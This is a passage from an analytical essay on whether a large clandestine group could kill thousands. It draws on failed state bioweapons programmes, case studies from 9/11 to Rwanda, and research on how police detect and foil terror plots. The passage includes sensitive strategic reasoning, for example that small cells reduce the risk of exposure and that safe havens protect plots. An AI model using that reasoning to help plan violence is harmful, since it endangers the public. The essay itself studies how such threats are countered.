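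The Soviet programme was far larger than the American one, with thousands of staff, and started 20 years earlier, but by the 1960s it had achieved about as much. After the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, it secretly expanded the work for two more decades, yet it never obtained the genetically engineered weapons it wanted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames political interference, projects split between distant sites, and secrecy. Some staff falsified results out of fear.

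The two smaller state programmes failed for partly different reasons. In Iraq, the regime replaced trained scientists with party loyalists, and its violence frightened the remaining staff. South Africa's scientists had almost complete freedom, but the director used that freedom to enrich himself. So neither tight control nor independence guarantees good work, and Shapiro describes terrorist leaders facing a similar problem.

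Secrecy may matter most for the thought experiment. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, the book contrasts the American programme before 1969, which let people share what they knew, with the Soviet programme after 1972, which compartmentalised knowledge and left little room for creativity. Compartmentalisation protects a clandestine group but harms its research, because the person who could solve a problem may never hear of it. Several thousand people in separate cells would be safer from the police than one large laboratory, but they would be much worse at learning.

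### Objections to the argument from tacit knowledge

Hymans, who admires the book, objects that it never defines success clearly enough. An army wants a weapon that works predictably and spares its own soldiers, but a group that wants mass death doesn't need either. The American and Soviet failures to meet military standards may therefore be weak evidence about whether a terrorist could kill many people. Hymans writes that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk could have killed tens of thousands in slightly different circumstances.

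Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident with a product still in development, and that a deadly substance is not yet a weapon. Her definition requires that a weapon can cause mass casualties when someone delivers it. This answers the charge of vagueness, but if an accident could have killed on that scale, the Soviet programme was already very dangerous years before it met her definition. Still, the people who caused the accident worked for a superpower, so it is weak evidence of what Aum could have made.

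Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its management was as bad as the book maintains. Perhaps the programme was so large that scientists could escape central oversight, as their Iraqi colleagues could not. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that some facility directors and politicians shielded good work from the system around them, but that their successes didn't spread to other sites. Her explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a bad organisation won't necessarily fail if a good director can make up for its faults.

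Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, wondered whether governments should let their enemies waste money on weapons that won't work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the idea because the United States and the Soviet Union had made such weapons work, and a project that fails in one setting can succeed in another if nobody interrupts it. She thinks interruption is one of the best defences, since inspections and police operations break up teams before their members have learned to work together. Aum's reaction to the fraud arrests of 1990 fits her view well.

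The only deadly terrorist attack with anthrax took place in 2001, when someone posted letters containing it to American news organisations and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked, because of his job. The case supports the view that skill is the main obstacle, and shows that one person with the skill doesn't need an organisation.

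### Is biotechnology becoming easier to use?

All five programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* had ended by the mid-1990s. Biology has changed a great deal since then, and many researchers believe it is going through "deskilling", in which better tools reduce the education and experience a task requires.

Kallenborn and Ackerman consider deskilling central to the danger from terrorists. They point to iGEM, an international competition in genetic engineering for school and university students. Hundreds of teams enter every year, and the winners do work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier. Online courses and cheaper equipment spread these abilities around the world. In one study, the US National Academies found bottlenecks in engineering dangerous microbes, but acknowledged that scientists could overcome most or all of them in time. Daniel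 Gerstein, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, went much further in 2015, writing that the world was "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack.

Egert answers that no legitimate research and no state or terrorist weapons programme has put the world on a path to anything of the kind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls it a fallacy to treat new equipment as a black box that anyone can use. She argues that even with modern tools, success depends on teams that build specific skills over years in one place. Other sceptics stress how much biologists still don't know, for example about how genes act in combination.

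Both sides are partly right. A student team shows that a routine task has become easier, but it works in the open, with teachers, a university laboratory and a goal that other people are glad to help with. A group in hiding has none of these. But tasks that are now routine in a good laboratory once required tacit knowledge, so the amount a newcomer must learn from other people can shrink. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, noted that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 appeared just as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book, and asked exactly when such tools would still require tacit knowledge and how often they would go wrong in practice.

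Programmes that closed 30 years ago are good evidence that organisations waste expertise, since the rivalry, fear and secrecy behind their failures still exist. They are much weaker evidence of how much expertise a project needs now, and nobody can answer that question from them. Capable AI systems add to the uncertainty because they can answer questions that a novice would once have had to take to an experienced colleague. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* discusses whether AI will make such weapons much easier to develop.

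If biotechnology does become easier, large groups may not be the ones that benefit most. Suppose a project that once needed 50 people who knew its purpose now needs only five. If each person has a 1% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance of keeping the secret for that year rises from about 60% to 95%. A small cell could then attempt something that used to require an organisation. A large group's other few thousand members would add little except money, and they would give the police more ways to discover the plan.

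## When armed groups have killed thousands

Terrorists have killed few people with unconventional weapons, but armed groups with simpler weapons have killed thousands. Four cases cover a wide range of group sizes: the attacks of 11 September 2001, Islamic State's massacre of captured soldiers at Tikrit in Iraq in June 2014, the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The genocide was not terrorism in the usual sense, because a government ran it, and many people would call the Tikrit massacre a war crime. But both show how many people an armed group can kill when nobody stops it.

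### The four cases

| | Preparation | Weapons | Safe base or state support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | About two and a half years | Hijacked airliners | Taliban protection in Afghanistan |
| Tikrit, 2014 | About a day, after two years of rebuilding the group | Firearms | Ungoverned parts of Iraq, then the captured city |
| 7 October 2023 | More than a year | Firearms and rockets | Hamas's rule over Gaza |
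| Rwanda, 1994 | Probably 15 months or more | Machetes, clubs and firearms | The state itself |

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that Osama bin Laden and his advisers agreed on the September 2001 plot in late 1998 or early 1999. Training began in autumn 1999. Nineteen hijackers killed 2,977 people. According to Fox News' *Major findings by the Sept. 11 commission in its final report*, the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. Aum Shinrikyo had spent more on its failed election campaign.

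At Tikrit, Islamic State captured a column of soldiers, cadets and volunteers who had left a nearby air academy as the Iraqi army collapsed. UNITAD's *Camp Speicher* (2024), a report by United Nations investigators, estimates that 100 to 150 Islamic State members shot about 1,700 of the captives over at least three days. Iraq Body Count's *625-1566 air force cadets executed by ISIS near Saddam's former palace* gives a lower estimate of 625 to 1,566 deaths.

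The attack of 7 October killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took 251 hostages, according to DW's *Israeli military says it failed to protect civilians*. An Israeli military inquiry reported by the newspaper Dawn concluded that about 5,000 attackers entered Israel in three waves. The first wave included more than 1,000 members of Hamas's elite force, the second 2,000 other fighters, and the third hundreds more fighters and several thousand civilians.

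In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April 1994. In *Contested Counting*, McDoom (2020) estimated that they had killed between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi by 19 July. Such estimates compare the number of Tutsi who survived with the number who lived in Rwanda beforehand, and both numbers are uncertain. The Rwandan government counted 1.07 million dead. Human Rights Watch (2014) puts the toll at more than half a million, or about three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi.

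The number of killers was just as uncertain until researchers interviewed them. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in attacks meant to kill or seriously injure civilians. He asked 210 convicted prisoners who had confessed how many people had joined in their attacks and how many places those people came from. The answers averaged 22 attackers from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government. Because the groups changed from day to day, he raised this to a best estimate of 30 to 35 for the whole genocide. He multiplied that by the roughly 5,850 cellules where killing took place, added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, and made a small deduction for areas with few attacks.

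Court records later gave a similar figure. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) estimates that the community courts that tried suspects after the genocide found between 229,000 and 234,000 people guilty of violent offences.

### Deaths per participant

| Case | People who carried out the attack | People killed | Deaths per participant |
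|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
| Tikrit, 2014 | 100–150 | About 1,700 | 11–17 |
| 7 October 2023 | About 5,000 | About 1,200 | 0.24 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 175,000–210,000 | 491,000–522,000 | 2.3–3.0 |

Deaths per participant do not rise with group size. The 19 hijackers killed more than twice as many people as the thousands who crossed from Gaza. By Jenkins's figures, even the jihadists who carried out attacks in the United States, most of them alone, killed nearly four people each on average. Four cases chosen for their high death tolls can't establish a general rule, but they rule out the assumption that every extra member adds the same number of deaths.

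The ratio depends heavily on who counts as a participant. The Algemeiner's *7,000 Gazans Took Part in Oct. 7 Attacks, New IDF Data Shows* (2024) reports an earlier Israeli estimate that 6,000 people crossed the border and about 1,000 more took part from inside Gaza. Using all 7,000 lowers the ratio from 0.24 to 0.17. But many of those who crossed came to loot. If the first wave of just over 1,000 fighters did all the killing, which is unlikely, the ratio would be about 1.2. In Rwanda, Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues counted between 847,000 and 888,000 participants when they included people guilty only of property crimes, which would lower the ratio to about 0.6.

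The figure of 157 for September 2001 is the most misleading because it counts only the hijackers. Al-Qaida's leaders chose and supervised the plot, and other members recruited, trained and funded the hijackers. If 300 people had helped in these ways, the figure would fall to about nine. That would greatly narrow the gap with 7 October, but closing it would take more than 12,000 supporters.

The attackers also had different aims and amounts of time. On 7 October many fought soldiers or took hostages. As many as 340 attackers were in the Be'eri kibbutz at once, and they killed 101 residents and abducted 32, according to Ynet's *Nukhba battalion spearheaded Be'eri infiltration on October 7, IDF reports*. By its own account, the army was absent for many hours. In Rwanda the killing lasted more than three months, and each participant killed an average of about 0.025 people a day, a tenth of the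 rate on 7 October. The Rwandan total was hundreds of times higher because many more people took part and the government let them continue.

### What a safe base provides

In all four cases, the attackers or their leaders had a place where hostile police could not reach them. In such a place, a group can survive betrayal, and it can recruit, train its members together and store weapons without the secrecy a clandestine group needs.

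Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq was weak and isolated by 2011. According to UNITAD, it rebuilt itself over the next two years in areas that the Iraqi state did not govern. In one such area, it appointed a local commander in the spring of 2012. It had only three or four members there, but neither residents nor security forces resisted, and the number grew. Eight prison breaks then added hundreds of people, including experienced commanders. A group that the police could reach would have had great difficulty absorbing so many fugitives.

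The investigators report that by early 2014, before the group took Tikrit, it had at most about 150 members across a large area that included the city and several other towns. They worked under cover, assassinating officials, attacking checkpoints and bombing roads and houses. That June, a similar number of members, 100 to 150, killed about 1,700 people in Tikrit within days. The killers included local members, newly arrived fighters and freed prisoners.

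The group could kill on that scale because government forces had collapsed. It controlled the roads on which it intercepted the column, and a palace complex where it could hold and shoot its captives over three days. It also found an exceptionally large number of potential victims in one place, because more than 2,500 men had walked out of a military base, most of them apparently in civilian clothes. Residents of Tikrit and nearby areas rescued hundreds of others who were trying to escape. Once the state recovered, it found some of the killers. Shafaq News reports that Iraqi courts had sentenced more than 50 people to death by August 2016, and that 36 of them were hanged.

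Al-Qaida's bombing of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed 224 people in August 1998, shows how a haven protects a plot from defectors and arrests. The 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* (2004) recounts that the group's cell in Kenya panicked in August 1997, after members read that al-Qaida's former finance chief had surrendered to Saudi Arabia and learned that American and Kenyan agents had searched their local manager's home. The manager's replacement warned that they were in grave danger. But the leaders were safe in Afghanistan, and within months they were assembling teams for the attacks.

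The leak in Kenya may have delayed the attack, but it did not ruin the whole plan, contrary to the simple model of exposure, in which one leak is enough. Al-Qaida kept its leaders, its money and its ability to send other people. A group based entirely in the country it attacked could lose all of these in one series of raids.

Hamas had even more protection, because it had governed Gaza since 2007. It could assemble a force of thousands a short distance from the people it meant to attack. Israel watched Gaza closely and still missed the warnings. Even if it had detected the force, it would have needed an army, rather than arrests, to stop thousands of armed men in territory that their own organisation controlled.

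None of this proves that territory causes mass killing. Groups may gain territory because they are already strong, and many groups hold territory without killing thousands of civilians in one attack. Asal and Rethemeyer found that groups with territory had killed more people, which is better evidence than four extreme cases, but the cases help explain how that could happen.

### Rwanda and the power of the state

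Of the four cases, only the Rwandan genocide killed more than 10,000 people, and it did so in many attacks rather than one. Most of the weapons were simple. Straus cites a government study that attributes 38% of the deaths to machetes, 17% to clubs and 15% to firearms, though he could not verify its accuracy.

Human Rights Watch's *The Organization* describes how the leaders of the Rwandan genocide used the existing army, ruling party and civil service. Soldiers and police started the killing and organised all the large massacres. Political parties supplied militias, which had about 2,000 trained members in the capital before the genocide, and fewer elsewhere, but grew to between 20,000 and 30,000 people once it began. Local officials, who were used to calling residents out for communal work, called them out to kill.

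According to Human Rights Watch (2006), Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda and an adviser to the organisation, concluded that the authorities had launched the violence "using the machinery of the state". The authorities had also armed local governments in advance. Another Human Rights Watch account describes a commune with 18 policemen that already had 26 rifles when it received eight more in January 1993. The purpose of any one delivery is hard to prove, but the commune had more rifles than its police could use.

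State control in Rwanda also reduced the need for willing killers. Des Forges thought that tens of thousands of people had joined in quickly and easily, and that hundreds of thousands had taken part reluctantly. Soldiers and police threatened Hutu who refused, so people who didn't want to join might not have been able to turn to the police for protection. The military also denied help to local officials who tried to stop the killing.

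Most participants may have killed nobody. The prisoners in Straus's survey admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. In his illustration, 200,000 perpetrators killed 500,000 people. If 180,000 of them were ordinary civilians who killed 0.7 people each, they killed 126,000 in all. The other 20,000, a tenth of the perpetrators, were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians. They would have killed the remaining 374,000 people, about three-quarters of the total, or nearly 19 each.

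That result depends on whether the prisoners told the truth. If they had actually killed an average of 1.5 people each, ordinary civilians would account for 54% of the deaths. Using court records, Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found that 11% of the people convicted accounted for 25% of the violent crimes, which also suggests less concentration. But one conviction can cover one death or hundreds. Human Rights Watch notes that some soldiers fired into crowds and may each have killed dozens or hundreds of people, while elsewhere whole groups killed a single person.

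Even if a minority did most of the killing, the large number of participants mattered because civilians searched houses and fields, guarded roadblocks and kept people from escaping. Several thousand killers in hiding could not count on a whole population for this help.

The government didn't need secrecy either. Before April 1994, diplomats, United Nations staff and human rights groups repeatedly warned that a genocide was being planned (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Foreign governments did not act on the warnings, and the people inside Rwanda who could have made arrests answered to the planners. The killing ended when a rebel army defeated the government.

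### Does 11 September fit?

The September 2001 attacks are the strongest counterexample to the view that a group must control territory to kill thousands. The hijackers controlled no territory and operated in small teams inside a country with a working government, where some of them had lived for more than a year. The pilots took flying lessons at American schools, so al-Qaida did not need to teach every skill in its own camps.

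The planners, however, were in Afghanistan. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaida had leaders who could supervise a major operation, a system for selecting and training recruits, and the means to move people and money over long distances. It had survived American missile strikes in 1998 and diplomatic pressure on the Taliban to expel bin Laden. Its survival gave the planners time to deal with problems in the plot. Several intended participants dropped out, others could not enter the United States, and one of the eventual pilots may have considered leaving, but the leaders had other recruits available.

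Al-Qaeda's leaders also disagreed about the September 11 attacks. In the summer of 2001 many of bin Laden's senior lieutenants opposed going ahead, as did Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, but bin Laden went ahead anyway. Such a quarrel could have destroyed a clandestine group, because any of the losers might have gone to the police, but al-Qaeda faced no hostile police force in Afghanistan. Omar's opposition also shows the limits of depending on a host, since a government that protects a group may not want the war that a large attack would bring.

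The plot was deadly despite being small. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed it, said that he originally proposed using ten aircraft and that bin Laden reduced the plan because of its scale and complexity. He may have been boasting, but if his account is true, al-Qaida chose to use fewer people than it might have.

Smaller attacks do not need a safe base. The Oklahoma City and Madrid bombings each killed more than 100 people, and both were largely local plots. The record therefore supports a link between a safe base and attacks that kill thousands, but not all mass-casualty attacks. Even for attacks that kill thousands, the evidence from inside policed countries comes mainly from one plot, September 11, and nobody can say how it would have gone without a base in Afghanistan.

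The hypothetical group could copy the small teams that al-Qaida used in 2001, and its other members might supply money and replacements. But it has no safe haven, so the police could reach its planners and everyone else who knew the plan. If its leaders lived abroad under a friendly government, as al-Qaida's did, the group would be considerably more dangerous than the thought experiment assumes.

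### The deadliest attacks since 2023

The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of government-backed militias, have fought Sudan's army since April 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the group and its allies killed at least thousands of people in the city of El Geneina between April and November 2023, in a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Massalit and other non-Arab communities. The group again killed large numbers of civilians when it captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. These killings resemble those in Tikrit and Rwanda because the killers were effectively an army and the victims had no working state to protect them.

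The deadliest attacks in terrorism databases have killed far fewer people. The African groups responsible for the worst of them in 2025 control territory or move through it freely, which fits the link between territory and high death tolls. But although these groups had bases and fighters, none of their attacks that year killed even 200 people, which shows that territory alone isn't enough.

The attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024 fits this pattern less well. Four gunmen killed more than 140 people in a heavily policed country, more than died in any single terrorist attack of 2025. Islamic State claimed responsibility, and American officials blamed its Afghan branch, so the attackers probably had an organisation abroad, like the hijackers of 2001 and the Mumbai gunmen of 2008. But no government protects that branch, and the Taliban have been trying to destroy it for years.

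## How states detect and stop plots

The hypothetical group has no safe haven, so it would survive only as long as its own country's police and intelligence services failed to find it or to act on what they found. Governments use several kinds of counter-terrorism measures, which work at different points between the decision to kill and the attack.

| Measure | What it acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
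| Tips from the public and families | Intent and recruitment | Someone who hears of a plan reports it |
| Informers and undercover officers | Recruitment and planning | Plotters looking for help approach someone who works with the police |
| Communications and financial intelligence | Coordination | Messages and payments connect people with known suspects |
| Controls on dangerous materials | Capability | Licences and checks make weapons harder to obtain |
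| Laws against preparing an attack | Every stage before the attack | Police can arrest people before they hurt anyone |
| Protection of targets | Execution | Guards, barriers and screening stop an attack or limit the deaths |
| Military action against havens | Leadership and training | Armed forces destroy camps and kill or capture leaders whom police cannot reach |

The laws support most of the other measures, because an early tip is of limited use if the police can't act on it. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly report, summarises the minimum definitions that the EU adopted in 2017. A terrorist offence is one of a list of intentional acts that may seriously damage a country, carried out to intimidate its population, coerce its government or destroy its basic structures. In Britain, preparing a terrorist act has been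 a crime since 2006 and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The hypothetical group makes no demands of any government, but its plan would break laws like these, or at least the ordinary laws against conspiracy to murder.

Protecting targets is the last stage of defence, and it seems to work best when the police already know something about the plot. In 2007 the Homeland Security Institute, an American research body, examined eight plots against aircraft and passenger trains. Schneier, in *Why Some Terrorist Attacks Succeed and Others Fail*, quotes its finding that events before the attack mattered most to whether a plot succeeded. Safeguards at airports and stations were most effective when combined with detection at the planning stage. Eight plots are too few to show how much each measure contributes.

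### What exposes a plot

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011), a study of unsuccessful attacks against the United States, found that in most cases the authorities had obtained very precise information about a specific plot and the group behind it. They usually got this information through domestic police and security work, not through espionage abroad. Analysts rarely uncovered plots by connecting scattered clues, although fiction and much criticism of intelligence agencies portray the work that way.

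Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) came to much the same conclusion in *Building on Clues*. They searched public sources for plots between 1999 and 2009 that were meant to cause casualties or wreck critical infrastructure at American targets outside war zones, and found 86. Eighteen reached execution, counting attacks that went wrong at the last moment, and the other 68 were foiled. For each foiled plot, they recorded who noticed the first clue.

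| Who noticed the first clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | 20 | 29% |
| Members of the public | 20 | 29% |
| State or local police | 15 | 22% |
| Intelligence agencies | 13 | 19% |

In 29 cases the first clue was a report of a specific plot. Twelve of these reports came from the public and another 12 from undercover officers or informers whom the plotters had asked for help. Police discovered 12 more plots while investigating other crimes. In half of these, the crime was unrelated to the plot, and officers found the plot by chance during routine work such as a traffic stop. Links between separate investigations led to a full investigation in only three cases. The data exclude plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret, so both this number and the agencies' 19% are probably too low.

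START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by Martha Crenshaw, Dahl and Margaret Wilson, covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. START is a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. The brief separates plots that failed because the plotters blundered or changed their minds from plots that someone else foiled, though a plot could count as both. Intervention wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots. Fifteen succeeded completely, ten succeeded in part, and six failed entirely through the plotters' own doing.

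Surveillance was the main way of foiling 36% of these plots, informers 29%, and tips from communities and families 17%. Tips make up a smaller share here than in the data from Strom's team, who included plots of every ideology and recorded only the first clue.

The authorities also learned of many plots early. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson could identify the stage of discovery for 114 plots, and in 61 of them the plotters were still only communicating what they meant to do. Thirteen of the 61 ended at that stage, and 21 ended while the plotters were trying to acquire the means. Twelve continued until the suspect tried to carry out the attack, in most cases because undercover officers had supplied a harmless imitation weapon and waited for him to use it. The authorities discovered another 30 plots only when the attack was under way.

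About a fifth of the known American plots went ahead in some form. Strom's team counted 18 of 86, START counted 25 of 121, and Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* counted 27 of 124 Islamist plots from September 2001 to 2017. The three studies share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Attackers killed someone in only ten of Mueller and Stewart's 124 plots, or 8%.

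The share of plots foiled also depends on which plots researchers include. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Adding 135 of them would reduce the foiled share from 79% to 31%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of attempts to kill, but the 79% figure applies only to such attempts.

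### Lone attackers and larger plots

In the simple model of secrecy, each extra member adds a risk of exposure, so plots with more members should fail more often. The American data offer some support for this prediction.

| Who was behind the plot | Plots | Reached execution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 35 | 10 | 29% |
| Small group | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Large group | 25 | 5 | 20% |

These numbers come from the percentages and totals that Strom and colleagues give. They mention 28 small-group plots at one point, but only 26 fits their other figures. Lone attackers did better than groups, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in seven if group size made no difference.

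START found a wider gap. Of the plots by people it classes as lone wolves or possible lone wolves, 63% had some success. That percentage matches 12 of 19 plots, which would leave 13 successes among the other 102, or about one in eight. But START's definition exaggerates the difference. It counts someone as a true lone wolf only if he has had no face-to-face contact with anyone he took for a fellow believer. This excludes people who plotted alone and then confided in an undercover officer, so the category omits many of the loners whom the police caught.

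Neither study includes a plot close to the size of the hypothetical group. Two-thirds of START's plots involved one person, and another sixth involved two. The "large groups" in the table are organisations such as al-Qaida, and Strom's team notes that small, fairly independent teams carried out most of these organisations' attacks. These data can suggest that a cell of five is easier to catch than one person, but they provide almost no evidence about 600 cells following one plan.

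### How terrorist groups end

Stopping a plot leaves the organisation behind it in place. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) studied 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 268 had ended, 136 had splintered and 244 were still active, according to ASIS International's *The End of Terror* (2013). Jones and Libicki assigned each of the 268 a main reason for its end.

| Main reason | Share | Approximate number |
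|---|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% | 115 |
| Police and intelligence services arrested or killed key members | 40% | 107 |
| Achieved its goals | 10% | 27 |
| Military force defeated it | 7% | 19 |

The hypothetical group has no demands to negotiate, so this comparison leaves out groups that ended through politics or victory. Of the 126 cases that remain, policing ended 85%. Jones and Libicki also conclude that policing is likely to be the most effective strategy against groups that cannot or will not give up violence. Military force worked best against large, well-armed groups fighting an insurgency.

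However, only 32% of the religious groups had ended, compared with 62% of all groups (a figure that includes the splintered ones). Large groups also tended to last longer than small ones. More than a quarter of those with over 10,000 members achieved victory, which groups of fewer than 1,000 rarely did. Many of the largest groups were probably fighting in countries where the police had lost control of territory, so their survival is weak evidence of how 3,000 people would fare in a well-policed country. The data also omit how many people each group killed before it ended. Police raids destroyed Aum's weapons programme, for example, but only after the group had attacked the Tokyo subway.

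### Recent counts in Britain and the EU

In October 2024, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots, meaning plots close to an attack, since 2017, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. A year later he said they had disrupted 19 since the start of 2020 and intervened in "many hundreds of developing threats", the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reported.

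If MI5 has kept the same definition, the two figures together imply that late-stage disruptions have become rarer. At most 19 of the 43 came after 2019, so at least 24 came from 2017 to 2019. That is at least eight a year, compared with just over three a year since. Yet the volume of terrorism investigations in 2025 was close to a record, and techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update* reports that investigators now focus mainly on individuals and small groups.

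Ten EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* (2026). It puts the death toll at five, while Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm* (2026) puts it at six. The yearly total varies considerably, with Defence24 reporting 28 attacks in 2022, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. In 2024, the authorities foiled 19 attacks and 34 were completed, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025).

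European police appear to stop fewer than half of all attacks, while American police stop about four in five. Most of that difference may come from how Europol and START count. Europol relies on what member states report under their own laws. If police arrest someone before he has a definite plan, Europol may count him among the 486 people arrested in 2025 but not count a foiled attack. START includes people who had only communicated their intentions.

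The hypothetical group's 3,000 members would be about six times the number of people arrested for terrorist offences across the EU in 2025. Police and intelligence services have organised their work around lone attackers and small cells, and nobody has seen how they would cope with so many plotters at once. But a government that learned of such a group would treat it as a national emergency, with far more officers and wider powers than in routine cases.

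### Few terrorists or good policing?

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, argue that most spending on counter-terrorism is wasted. Islamist terrorists killed about six people a year in the United States between September 2001 and 2017, while 431 Americans drowned in bathtubs in 2011. Critics reply that the death toll is low because the police stop plots. Mueller and Stewart respond that nearly all of the plotters in the 97 foiled cases were naive, gullible and disorganised. They estimate that if the police had stopped none of them, the yearly toll might have risen to 12 or perhaps 18.

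They then ask how many lives the spending would have to save to be worth its cost. Even with a high value placed on each life and a low estimate of the spending, the answer is 11,797 lives a year. Put another way, the spending would have to prevent more than one attack like that of September 2001 every other year. (The second test is presumably easier to meet because such an attack also does enormous economic damage.)

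Two reports from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2010), in *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, counted 30 foiled plots since September 2001. Law enforcement had stopped 28 of them, and passengers and crew had overpowered the attackers in the other two. They concluded that the system had generally worked well. Carafano and Zuckerman (2011), in *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, raised the count to 40 and treated the absence of another large attack as evidence of success. Dick Cheney, the former vice president, went much further and said in 2009 that the new security measures had saved "perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives".

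Defenders also argue that the public record omits plots that officials stopped in secret, and that security measures deter people from plotting. Mueller and Stewart respond to both arguments.

- On secret plots, they quote Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher who had access to classified reports. He had seen no significant plot that the government had disrupted without disclosing it, and thought officials went out of their way to take credit.
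- On deterrence, they accept that security has put terrorists off some targets, including aircraft. But a determined attacker could choose another target, so deterrence of this kind cannot explain why there are so few attacks of any sort.

They also point out that most people jailed in terrorism-related cases in the United States serve short sentences, and that none had attempted terrorism after release. This is good evidence that many were never very dangerous, although prison and supervision may have changed some minds. Europe's experience has been different. In November 2019, a man whom Britain had released early from a terrorism sentence killed two people near London Bridge.

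Mueller and Stewart are convincing about the average plotter and about total spending. An attack like that of September 2001 once every 20 years would add an average of about 150 deaths a year, which is still far below 11,797. But their calculation assesses counter-terrorism spending as a whole, and a poor return on the whole budget doesn't mean that every programme has a poor return. Some expensive programmes may have prevented very little, while cheap ones, such as following up tips, may have prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

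If the police have mostly faced incompetent people, their record is weak evidence of how they would do against the several thousand committed people in the thought experiment, some of whom would be capable. Researchers disagree even about how capable al-Qaida was. Mueller and Stewart describe its core as an organisation of almost trivial proportions that "got horribly lucky once", whereas Jones and Libicki judged in 2008 that it remained strong and competent.

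### Why the data cannot settle the dispute

Nobody can count the plots that people never began because they expected to be caught. Researchers can count foiled plots, but they can't tell which ones would have gone ahead. If only one in four of Mueller and Stewart's 97 foiled plots would have led to an attack, the police prevented about 24 attacks, and their success rate falls from 78% to 47%. At one in ten, it falls to 27%.

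Sting operations make this uncertainty worse. A suspect tells an informer that he wants to attack, an undercover officer offers him a weapon that doesn't work, and the police arrest him when he tries to use it. This shows that he was willing to kill, but not that he could have found a real weapon or would have kept looking for one without encouragement. START acknowledges that early detection has drawn criticism over possible entrapment, in which the authorities induce someone to commit a crime. Dahl reports that groups that study terrorism trials have argued that the government exaggerates the number of plots it has foiled.

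The fall in MI5's late-stage disruptions might mean that there are fewer serious plots, that officers now step in sooner, or that they are missing more plots. Fewer serious plots would support Mueller and Stewart, while earlier intervention would support the defenders. The published counts don't show which explanation is right.

Controlled comparisons would help, but few exist. A systematic review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 items and found only seven studies that evaluated counter-terrorism measures with even moderate rigour. Some of the measures studied appeared to have no effect or to make matters worse. Airport metal detectors, for example, reduced hijackings, but other kinds of attack seem to have increased. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) noted that few studies had quantitatively compared successful and unsuccessful jihadist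 plots.

Governments also lack an agreed measure of success. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism*, a book on American policy, says that ideas of successful counter-terrorism have varied considerably since 2001. A policy that halved the number of small attacks and did nothing about large ones would look excellent if success meant fewer attacks, but poor if it meant preventing large ones.

### Missing information and disbelieved warnings

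Strom's team looked for missed chances to stop the 18 American plots that reached execution. In 11, they found no reference to an earlier clue that could have stopped the attack. In four, including the most notorious attack, the authorities had a clue but did not fully pursue it or pass it on. In the other three, the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. The problem in most of the 18 seems to have been missing information.

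Before September 2001 the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia and travelled to the United States, but it did not tell the FBI or the aviation authorities in time. FBI officials did not authorise a search of the computer of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaida member in custody, or follow up an agent's request to investigate suspicious flight students in Phoenix. Warnings of an attack grew more urgent that summer. The government missed the plot partly because different agencies and officials held the clues, and partly because, as Brookings notes, few analysts or policymakers then thought that small conspiracies truly threatened national security.

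Japan failed to stop Aum mostly because the police did not investigate it adequately. They left their samples untested and were wary of appearing to persecute a registered religious body. Aum's members had given the police many reasons to look more closely, but no one had put together a warning for officials to accept or reject.

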